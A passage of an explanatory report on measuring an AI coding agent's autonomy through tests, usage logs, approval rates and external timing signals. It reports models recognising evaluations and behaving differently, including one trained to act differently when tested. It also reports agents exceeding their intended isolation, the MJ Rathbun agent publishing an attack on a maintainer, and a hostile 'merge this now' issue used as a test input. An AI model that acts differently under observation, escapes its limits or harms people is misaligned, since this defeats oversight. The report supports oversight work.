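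The tests must also resemble the agent's real work. Three hundred well-written bug reports reveal little about how the agent would handle an issue like "urgent, merge this now, the maintainer has already agreed". Since anyone can open an issue in a public repository, the maintainers should include some hostile ones. They should also reject some of the agent's requests and leave others unanswered for a day, because an agent that waits for an hour may look for a way to proceed without an answer after twelve.

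### Agents that recognise a test

Even realistic tasks may not be enough if the agent can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models could distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1.

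The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest, so later models may well do better. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall but 0.95 for agents at work, which is worrying for anyone testing agents. But some of the measured skill may depend on the choice of transcripts. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in ratings of real sessions came from which model had written them, and all the models they compared rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the least test-like.

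Li and colleagues measured only recognition, and a model that recognises a test may still behave normally. Studies disagree on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Model organism experiments, which train a model to have a particular fault so that researchers can study it, show that the fault is possible. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code in evaluations but not in real use. When they altered the model's internal activity to make it treat a test as real use, it added fewer type hints.

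Results for ordinary models are less consistent. The same review cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem also found effects on safety-related behaviour, but their size and even direction varied between models. Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Nayan and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, which may help explain the disagreement.

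None of these experiments appears to have measured how often an agent asks for approval. An agent might ask more often in a test because it expects a grader to reward caution. It might also ask less often because it has worked out that the repository is a copy and its actions will have no real consequences. A test could therefore understate or overstate the agent's autonomy.

The possible error is large. Suppose the repository agent recognises 80% of tests and always waits for approval when it does. The 80% is invented and can't be calculated from an AUROC. Only about 60 of 300 clean runs would then be evidence of how the agent behaves in real use, and the upper bound on unapproved merges would rise from 1% to about 5%. The maintainers wouldn't know the bound had risen, because they can't see which tests the agent recognised.

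*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A model that makes no such remarks may still have recognized the test, so Li and colleagues treat stated recognition as a lower bound on actual recognition.

Using real work can make a test less recognisable. In shadow mode, an agent receives live cases but its decisions have no effect. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent this way at a Vietnamese bank, where it screened new customers against sanctions lists. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The maintainers could run the repository agent on incoming issues, on its usual four-hour timer, and record its attempts to merge without carrying them out. The agent might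 still notice that its merges never appear in the project.

Testing barriers avoids most of this difficulty. When the maintainers log in as the agent and the site blocks an unapproved merge, the result depends on the site's settings, not on how the model interprets its situation.

### Stricter checks for higher levels

A relying party with limited time has to decide how much evidence to demand at each level. Tuan and Sanyal propose that checks should grow stricter as autonomy rises. Their scale has four levels: at L0 an agent suggests actions, at L1 it plans them for a person to approve, at L2 it acts within limits and asks when it is unsure, and at L3 it acts alone within its permissions and reports afterwards. They write the rule as follows, where *S* is the set of test scenarios and *θ* is the pass rate required:

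if level *j* is higher than level *i*, then |*S*ⱼ| > |*S*ᵢ| and *θ*ⱼ > *θ*ᵢ

An agent at a higher level must therefore face more scenarios and pass a larger share of them. Tuan and Sanyal present this as a design requirement and do not claim to have proved it. They leave engineers to set the numbers for each level. Their own implementation gives one pair of thresholds. It approves agents that pass at least 95% of scenarios, rejects those that pass less than 80%, and sends the rest to a person for review.

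Their pilot study compared four ways of generating test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare. It did not test the rule, because every test suite had 30 scenarios whatever the agent's level. Scenarios based on a structured description of an industry's rules covered 48.3% of a checklist of legal requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on invented customer types. Their advantage over scenarios from a model given only the agent's role and industry was not statistically significant. The framework requires 95% coverage, about twice what the best method achieved, and no agent in the pilot met the 95% pass rate.

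Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that they have not calibrated the thresholds against real incidents. Claude Sonnet 4 generated the scenarios in the main experiment and judged all the scenarios. Tuan also founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. These limitations do not make the rule wrong, but the study provides no evidence that following it prevents harm.

The statistics of failure-free test runs support the rule better than the pilot does. If an agent passes all 30 scenarios in a suite, we can be 95% confident only that its true pass rate is above about 90%. Showing a pass rate above 95% with the same confidence takes at least 59 scenarios without a failure. A person who reviews each action will catch some of the remaining failures before they do harm, but without review they all take effect, so testing has to find them first.

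Letting the repository agent merge alone requires much more checking than letting it merge with the operator's approval. With approval, the maintainers need to check a barrier, which might take an afternoon. To let it merge alone, they would need evidence that its changes are good, because no barrier can detect a bad fix. If they could tolerate one bad merge a year, and the agent made one merge on each of its six daily runs, they would need about 6,600 varied test merges without a bad one. That would take three years at the agent's normal pace, or less with copies running in parallel, and a maintainer would have to judge every merge.

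## Measuring autonomy from records of use

The repository agent has been opening pull requests for several weeks, and the record of that work shows how often a person stepped in. Tests can only suggest how an agent will behave, so a record of use is the most direct evidence of exercised autonomy, provided that the relying party can see and interpret it.

### What the records contain

Most coding agents keep similar logs. A session is one continuous period of use, made up of turns. A turn starts with an instruction from the user and lasts until the agent stops. During a turn, the agent alternates between calling the model and calling tools. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of logs from developers' own coding agents, treats only the first step after each instruction as user-initiated, because the results of tool calls prompt all the later ones.

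Five kinds of entry in records of use are relevant to autonomy: instructions, approvals, interruptions, tool calls, and stops initiated by the agent, such as a pause to ask a question. Researchers combine these entries into a few measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Turn duration | Time from when the agent starts work until it stops |
| Time between human inputs | Time from one instruction, approval or interruption to the next |
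| Automatic approval rate | Share of sessions in which the agent needs no approval from a person |
| Interventions per session | Interruptions and corrections, divided by the number of sessions |
| Human involvement rate | Share of the agent's actions in which a person took part |

The automatic approval rate measures granted autonomy, because it depends on a setting. The other measures are meant to capture exercised autonomy. Turn duration and time between human inputs are easy to confuse. If an agent finishes a job in five minutes and then waits overnight for its user, the turn lasts five minutes, but twelve hours may pass between human inputs.

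### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic published a study of these measures in February 2026, using two sources of data. The first was Claude Code. Because it is Anthropic's own product, the researchers could follow whole sessions and count approvals and interruptions, but it is only one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for programming. The second was Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. The API covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but the researchers could examine only one tool call at a time.

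The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

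The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that it came not only from better models but also from users gaining trust and attempting more ambitious tasks. It concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Figures from its own staff are consistent with this. Between August and December, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, with Claude judging which tasks succeeded.

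Users also changed their habits with experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to newcomers checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, automatic approval raises granted autonomy more than exercised autonomy.

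That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. And an interruption isn't always supervision. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had all the help they needed.

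*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, is less reassuring. Developers who reported granting more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. The sample was not representative and the developers described their habits from memory, but Anthropic's logs can't show how closely users were watching either.

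### A million tool calls

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude classify each one from its context. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73% of calls, a person appeared to be involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Some of these may have been simulations, which Anthropic can't distinguish from real use.

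The 73% is an upper bound because Claude overcounted human involvement more often than it missed it. In a selection that Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. This can happen when an agent's context contains text from people who aren't steering it, such as users whose messages it moderates. The repository agent's context is full of issues written by people who don't supervise it.

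Anthropic also can't see whether a person reviews the agent's output later. So 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the context, but the share of actions that somebody eventually checks could be higher.

Anthropic can't group API requests into sessions, so it can't calculate their turn durations or interventions per session. Counting individual calls also gives the busiest agents the most weight. Suppose one coding agent makes 990 calls without human involvement, and ten booking agents each make one call with a person's approval. A person was involved in 1% of the calls, even though ten of the eleven agents worked with human approval.

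Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, to 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the average is a poor guide to human involvement in the long, difficult jobs that a relying party is likely to worry about most.

### Why turn length misleads

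Other researchers have timed coding agents with different data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses almost 18,000 sessions collected from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, from one week in June 2026. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code usage data and output measures from GitHub.

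| Study | What it timed | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code turns | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes (99.9th percentile, early January 2026) |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code turns | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes (99.9th percentile) |
| Liu and colleagues | Copilot turns | 63 seconds | 6.5 minutes (90th percentile) |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code sessions | 1 minute | 94 minutes (99.9th percentile) |

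In all the studies, most uses were short and a few were very long. Comparing the results more closely is risky because the studies covered different people and defined their units differently. Jellyfish Research adds one minute to every turn it times, so a median of one minute may show little more than that the typical turn was very short. In the Copilot data, the mean turn lasted 396 seconds, over six times the median, so the length of an "average turn" depends heavily on whether it is a mean or a median.

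A turn can become shorter or longer while the agent's autonomy stays the same. Anthropic offers a fast mode that generates text 2.5 times as quickly. If a 45-minute turn was spent entirely on generating text, it would take 18 minutes in that mode, with the same instructions and no more supervision. Slower service makes turns longer. The makers of the code editor Zed, who publish usage data, found that one model's 90th-percentile response time rose 44% in three weeks.

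Parallel work also distorts the measure. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent started at least one subagent, a separate agent that does part of the job. If four subagents work at the same time for half an hour, they do two hours of work in a half-hour turn.

Long turns may contain very little work. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for automated tests to finish and another that ran a check every ten minutes and produced no output. It also measured supervision as the share of a turn during which a person was active. That share was 30% or less in 83% of the longest turns and in 9% of the shorter ones. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because one minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but under 2% of an hour-long one.

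Counting actions instead of minutes keeps an agent's speed from affecting the measure. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each instruction led to about ten actions on average, with about five for novices and twelve for experts. But experts also give more precise instructions, so the agent may have less to decide in each action. The researchers also had Claude judge who made the decisions in each session. It attributed to people about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

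A drop in interventions is also ambiguous, because the agent may be making fewer mistakes or the user may have stopped checking its work. *Wink* (2026) reports that a system for correcting coding agents reduced engineers' interventions per session by 4.2% in a live trial. Fewer mistakes are the more likely explanation there because the trial had a comparison group, but an ordinary log doesn't show which of the two caused a drop.

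The measured rate of intervention also depends on what counts as an intervention. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns but objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of their prompts. Counting only interruptions would miss nearly all of these objections and corrections. In their data, Claude stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic had found the opposite. Even for the same product, the results depend on whose sessions researchers study.

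Both Anthropic studies cover only interactive use of Claude Code, in which a person is at least nominally present. The later study excluded non-interactive use, which the company says is a substantial share of activity. An agent that starts on a timer, like the repository agent, would probably be excluded.

### Nominal and real approval

A log records the same approval whether or not the user read the request, and the best recent evidence suggests that people often approve without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Careful readers might accept as many if nearly all the prompts concerned routine commands. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when considering a whole proposal.

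Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue".

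The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But low stakes don't easily explain why they did worse later in a session. Anthropic published the result to promote an alternative to manual approval. It published no figures on how quickly people answered the prompts, which would help show how many approvals were reflexive.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of all respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so an operator's thoughtful comments on code are weak evidence that he also reads permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a long run of approvals doesn't establish that a user trusts the agent.

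A user who reads an approval prompt may still not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

A different weakness of automatic approval rates is that companies can change the default. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode, where a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) replaces the permission prompts, so the share of sessions with automatic approval will rise even if no user chooses it. Sessions that still use prompts may also have fewer prompts than they seem to. By June 2026, about half of active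 command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of those rules allow practically any code to run.

In the same test, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the other 11% would have run. Auto mode may well be safer than having people approve actions without paying attention, but an agent running in it still has high autonomy because no person approves its actions.

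### The repository agent's log

The invented log below covers six runs of the repository agent, three on a day under its original settings and three on a day after its operator switched on automatic approval. The agent has no merge rights yet, so the approvals are for opening pull requests. On each day it makes 100 tool calls, three of which open a pull request.

| Run | Approval required | Automatic approval |
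|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Works for 12 minutes and asks for approval; the operator approves 3 minutes later | Works for 12 minutes and opens a pull request |
| 12:00 | Works for 18 minutes and asks; the operator requests a correction 12 minutes later; the agent works for 6 more minutes, and he approves after 1 minute | Works for 10 minutes; the operator interrupts with a correction; the agent works for 8 more minutes and opens a pull request |
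| 16:00 | Works for 9 minutes and asks; the operator approves a 400-line change 4 seconds later | Works for 9 minutes and opens a pull request |

The measures below cover the twelve hours from 08:00 to 20:00, when the next run begins. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops for a person or finishes.

| Measure | Approval required | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn duration | 10.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
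| Average time between human inputs | 3 hours (4 inputs) | 12 hours (1 input) |
| Runs with automatic approval | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Interventions per run | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Tool calls that a person approved | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Pull requests that a person approved | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

After the operator stopped approving pull requests, the median turn became slightly shorter because his interruption split one run in two. Anyone who looked only at turn duration would conclude that the agent had become less autonomous. Interventions per run didn't change. The approval counts do show the change, but under the original settings the operator could have claimed 3% human approval by counting tool calls or 100% by counting pull requests.

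The nominal count of his approvals for the first day is also too high. Nobody reads 400 lines in four seconds, so a stricter count would give him two real approvals out of three. He might have read the change elsewhere before the request arrived, but then he should be able to show some record of it.

A slow approval is much weaker evidence that someone did read the change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub in 2025. From the first half of their reviews to the second, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. They also left about 22% fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The researchers think the pull requests spent longer in a queue while reviewers spent less effort on each, though they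 can't rule out that the agents' code had improved. The same caution applies to the maintainers' own reviews as well as the operator's.

Three runs a day for two days would be far too little evidence for a real decision. A month contains about 180 runs, enough to show whether the four-second approval was an exception.

### Who holds the logs

The repository agent's operator has the most complete record but may never have looked at it. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they log or audit their agents' actions. The model's provider has the requests that reach its API, and the company that makes the agent's software may have whole sessions. An employer can collect usage data from its staff's agents, as the companies in Jellyfish Research's dataset do. The maintainers have none of these records by default.

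Where an agent runs may affect who can see its records. GitHub's cloud agent works on GitHub's own servers and leaves traces that anyone can view on public projects, whereas work in a developer's editor usually stays private, as *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) explains. *AgentLogs* (2026) gathered such traces, including over 28 million tool calls and the developers' original requests. If the operator moved his agent to a platform like GitHub's, the maintainers could follow each run without relying on his copy of the log.

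Even a complete log can be misread. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that when an agent starts new sessions, the messages it writes can look the same as messages a person typed. For the repository agent, a script that counts "user" messages would record six human inputs a day from the timer alone, even if the operator typed nothing.

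Records can also show that a developer is wrong about its own design, as they did when METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their intended isolation.

The maintainers could ask the operator for a month of records, containing:

- the approval setting, with the date of every change to it;
- for each pull request, who or what approved the final version, when the agent asked, when the approval came, and how large the change was;
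- the number of instructions, interruptions, corrections and rejected requests, with automatic messages counted separately;
- complete logs of a few runs that the maintainers choose, so that the operator can't select the best ones.

If he turned manual approval back on, the maintainers could also test his attention, much as Anthropic did with its testers. With his consent, three of the agent's requests during the month would contain an obvious fault, and the maintainers would keep those changes out of the project. An operator who catches 80% of such faults would miss all three less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). One who catches 13.6% would miss all three about 65% of the time (0.864³ ≈ 0.645). Three misses would therefore be a strong sign that his approvals are nominal.

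### The privacy cost

Agent logs can contain sensitive information as well as evidence of supervision. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of their 45 coding sessions. A log may also include private code, customers' data and messages the operator typed in frustration. Baumann and colleagues used automated tools to remove names, email addresses and credentials from their collection before publishing it, but such tools can miss some of them.

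Removing all the content from a log is safer but makes the log less useful. Liu and colleagues had no prompts, code or details of tool calls, so they could measure how long turns lasted but couldn't have told a detailed instruction from the single word "continue". Their data still linked each user's sessions through anonymised identifiers, and timestamps alone can reveal when a person works and sleeps. Anthropic's researchers faced a similar trade-off. Privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying data, so they had to rely on Claude's classifications.

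As a compromise, Khan and Kumar K S propose a ledger that records events without their content. Each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from that entry and the hash before it, so changing an old entry makes every later hash wrong. In their prototype, the ledger was 20% of the size of the original logs and contained none of the credentials. An operator who controls the whole ledger could still alter an entry and recalculate everything after it. The maintainers can guard against this by collecting the latest hash after each run. However, they cannot use a ledger to detect an event that the operator's software never recorded.

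For the repository agent, a ledger of all runs and full logs of a few would probably be enough. If the operator also uses the agent for private work, he could keep this project's sessions in a separate log and hand over only that log.

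## Inferring autonomy from outside

If the operator won't share his records, the maintainers have only the evidence available to any platform: what the account posts, when it posts, and how its software behaves when it connects. Researchers have tried to use such evidence to determine whether a person is behind an account. The largest attempt concerned Moltbook.

### The people behind Moltbook's agents

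Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where AI agents would post and people would only watch. Within days its agents appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. By early February the site claimed to have about 1.5 million agents.

Wiz, a cloud security company, found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed only 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Nothing limited registrations, so a short program could have added millions more agents. People could also post as "AI agents" by sending the site an ordinary web request. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", as Fortune (2026) reports. The database also exposed the agents' access tokens, and the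 Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that a stranger with a token could act as someone else's agent.

The number of owners is limited evidence about autonomy. A high ratio of agents to owners could mean that more of the posts were unsupervised, since someone with 88 agents can hardly read everything the agents write, but it doesn't show who wrote any particular post. Early studies of the forum left that question open. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the first three and a half days, could not verify that all the content came from autonomous agents rather than people or simple bots. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) also notes that verification was weak or absent.

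### Li's timing method

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to infer from the timing of posts whether agents were acting on their own. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that MJ Rathbun also used. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a timer called a heartbeat, and Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits. On each visit, the agent reads the forum and decides whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person telling it to post would make them less regular.

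The method measures evenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean:

CV = *s* / *x̄*

Suppose the intervals between one account's posts are 4.0, 4.2, 3.8, 4.1 and 3.9 hours. Their mean is 4.0 hours and their standard deviation is about 0.16, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.04. A second account's intervals are 0.2, 9, 1, 14 and 0.5 hours. Their mean is 4.94 hours and their standard deviation is about 6.25, so the coefficient is about 1.27. The two accounts post almost equally often, but the second is far less regular.

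Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 accounts over two weeks. Li excluded comments from the calculation because an OpenClaw agent can answer a mention at any time. Excluding accounts with fewer than five posts left 9,838 accounts, or 17.6% of the total.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's classification | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
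| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

Li also looked for the first account to post about each of six topics that had attracted attention, including machine consciousness and the crustacean religion. None of the six accounts was clearly autonomous, and Li concludes that people were behind most of the content that made headlines. But Li could classify only four of the six by their timing. If those four were a random draw from the accounts in the table, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none was autonomous. The result is very weak evidence that people started these topics.

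### What makes timing uneven

A scheduled agent can have uneven timing without any human involvement, because it doesn't have to post on every visit. Suppose it visits every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. The mean interval between its posts is 4/*p* hours and the standard deviation is 4√(1 − *p*)/*p*, so

CV = √(1 − *p*).

An agent that posts on half of its visits scores about 0.71, which Li counts as unclear, even if its owner hasn't looked at it for a week. To score below 0.5, an agent must post on more than three-quarters of its visits.

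The accounts Li classed as autonomous don't fit the four-hour heartbeat well either. They made a median of 11.3 posts a day, but an agent that visits every four hours and posts once each time can make only about six. Many probably ran on another schedule, and some may have been ordinary scripts.

A platform outage can also make a regular account look irregular. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after the security breach and returned on 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, although the times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Li describes removing only intervals under one second, so the shutdown seems to count as an interval between posts.

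An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the full two weeks, except during the shutdown, would have 67 four-hour intervals and one of 68 hours. Its coefficient would be about 1.57, and Li's method would class it as human-influenced even though nobody had prompted any of its posts. With a 44-hour shutdown, the coefficient would still be about 1.02.

Li's main evidence that the method works comes from the site's shutdown. The site reset every agent's access token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that human-operated agents returned first. But many of these accounts had presumably posted before the shutdown, and the long gap it left between their posts may have made their timing irregular.

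Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that 47.9% of the accounts looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February, and attributes this to scheduled agents that needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. The two percentages cover different periods, so both could be correct, but Li's explanations conflict on whether scheduled agents needed a person to reconnect them. The short window may also explain some of the 47.9%. Li found that lengthening the observation period from ten to fourteen days lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, because some accounts that had seemed regular turned out not to be.

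### Checks against other signals

Li expected the timing to agree with other signs of human influence in the posts, such as promotional wording or phrases that suggested a completed task, and in the profiles of the owners' Twitter accounts. Neither set of signs was significantly associated with timing. Cramér's V was 0.04 for both, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

Li interprets this as a sign that people influence agents in several unrelated ways. It is at least as likely that one or more of the signals doesn't measure human influence at all. Accounts with known supervision could show which explanation is right, but Li had none and acknowledges this as a limitation.

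Regular timing suggests an autonomous agent in the analysis of Moltbook posts but human manipulation in the analysis of comments. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the first part of the study. When two of them commented on the same post, the median interval between their comments was 12 seconds. Li regards this mechanical precision as evidence that a person was running a script.

Li also argues that a regular rhythm is hard to fake because doing so takes sustained effort. That is true for someone posting by hand, but a timed script can publish prewritten posts every four hours without using an AI model. The method would class the script's account as autonomous even though a person had written every word.

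The opposite error occurs when an unsupervised agent reacts to events. *MoltNet* (2026), a later study of 148,000 Moltbook agents over a month, found that agents posted more after one of their posts had received many upvotes. Such a burst raises the coefficient of variation even if the owner did nothing.

None of the later Moltbook studies appears to have tested Li's classifications on accounts whose supervision was known. Researchers could create such accounts themselves. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), one agent's configuration file, which other Moltbook users couldn't see, contained instructions giving it "FULL autonomy" on the forum and telling it not to wait for human input. Running agents like this alongside others whose owners approve or dictate each post would show how often the timing method is wrong. Without such a test, the 15.3% and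 54.8% figures describe only how regularly accounts posted, and the proportion that people directed remains unknown. Li, who finished the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, warns that errors may remain.

### How approval affects the repository agent's timing

Timing is a poor guide to whether an operator approves an agent's actions. According to its log, the repository agent described earlier opened pull requests at 08:15, 12:37 and 16:09 on the day the operator approved each one, and at 08:12, 12:18 and 16:09 on the day approval was automatic. The intervals between pull requests had a coefficient of variation of about 0.15 on the first day and 0.04 on the second. Li's method needs at least five posts, but it would classify both arrangements as autonomous if the agent continued in the same way.

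The timer largely determines these intervals, and the operator's approval adds only a delay. If his delays are independent and have a standard deviation of *σ* hours, the intervals between pull requests have a standard deviation of √2 *σ*, and

CV = √2 *σ* / 4.

The coefficient stays below 0.5 as long as *σ* is less than about 1.4 hours. An operator who promptly reads and approves every change will therefore make his agent look autonomous, while one who clicks "approve" at random times of day without reading could make it look human-influenced.

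### MJ Rathbun's 59 hours

Examining one account closely can reveal more than a single statistic. After MJ Rathbun published its attack on Matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh, Shambaugh asked for help analysing the account's activity. Robert Lehmann showed him how, and Shambaugh then compiled a fuller record of the account's GitHub activity.

The third part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an agent that worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. Eight hours in, it published an attack on Shambaugh. He calls the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but adds that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the attack.

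Shambaugh was right to separate the question of whether a person was posing as an agent from the question of whether a person prompted the attack. Hardly anyone could type for 59 hours, so it is unlikely that one person was posing as an agent throughout. But the record reveals little about who prompted the attack in the eighth hour. The operator could have ordered it, gone to bed and left the agent running. Or, as Shambaugh suggests, someone could have started the session with instructions to hit back at anyone who tried to stop the agent.

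He also plotted the account's activity by time of day, which might have shown when its owner was awake. The plot was not much use because the agent was often responding to other people, and Shambaugh thinks it mostly reflected when users in the United States were active. The agent's own statements were no clearer. In one comment, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting time arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance.

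According to the technology news site The Decoder, the operator came forward in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human intervention. The operator apologised to Shambaugh and claimed not to have commissioned the attack or read it before publication.

This account fits what Shambaugh had inferred, but it is also the version that leaves the operator least to blame. It is still a declaration, and the activity record can't confirm the part about the attack. Shambaugh's estimate of a one-in-five chance that the operator directed or approved the attack seems reasonable on this evidence.

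The maintainers can use the night-time part of his analysis. If one person approves every pull request, those from the repository agent's runs at midnight and 04:00 should usually wait until morning. Pull requests that appear at 04:10 every night for a month would be strong evidence against this, unless the operator lives in another time zone or shares the work. The maintainers could then ask him who approved them. If the night-time delays suddenly disappeared, they would also have a rough date for the change to automatic approval.

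### Telling browser agents from people

Platforms can also examine how a visitor's browser behaves. Many websites already do this to keep out bots, usually with detectors that classify every visitor as "human" or "bot". *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested four such detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser.

| Type of detector | Agent sessions classed as human |
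|---|---|
| Neural network (MLP) | 39.1% |
| Transformer for tabular data (SAINT) | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 0% |

The researchers then added "agent" as a third category and trained new detectors on examples of all three. In all 30 runs of the experiment, the new detectors identified every agent session in the test data without misclassifying any person or bot as an agent. They also caught every agent that tried to disguise itself, including those that replayed mouse movements recorded from real people.

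The disguises failed because Claude controlled the browser through Playwright, software that can click without the stream of small movements a physical mouse produces first. The researchers had expected agents to be recognisable by their pauses while the model decided what to do, but the detectors still caught every agent without the measurements designed to capture those pauses. The detectors had learned to recognise the automation software, so they might miss an agent that controls the mouse through the computer's operating system, which the study did not test.

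The perfect scores also come from fairly artificial data. The human sessions were recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and the bot sessions were simulated. When Choudhary and colleagues removed the measurements, such as typing speed, that were most likely to reflect this difference in tasks, the detectors still found every agent.

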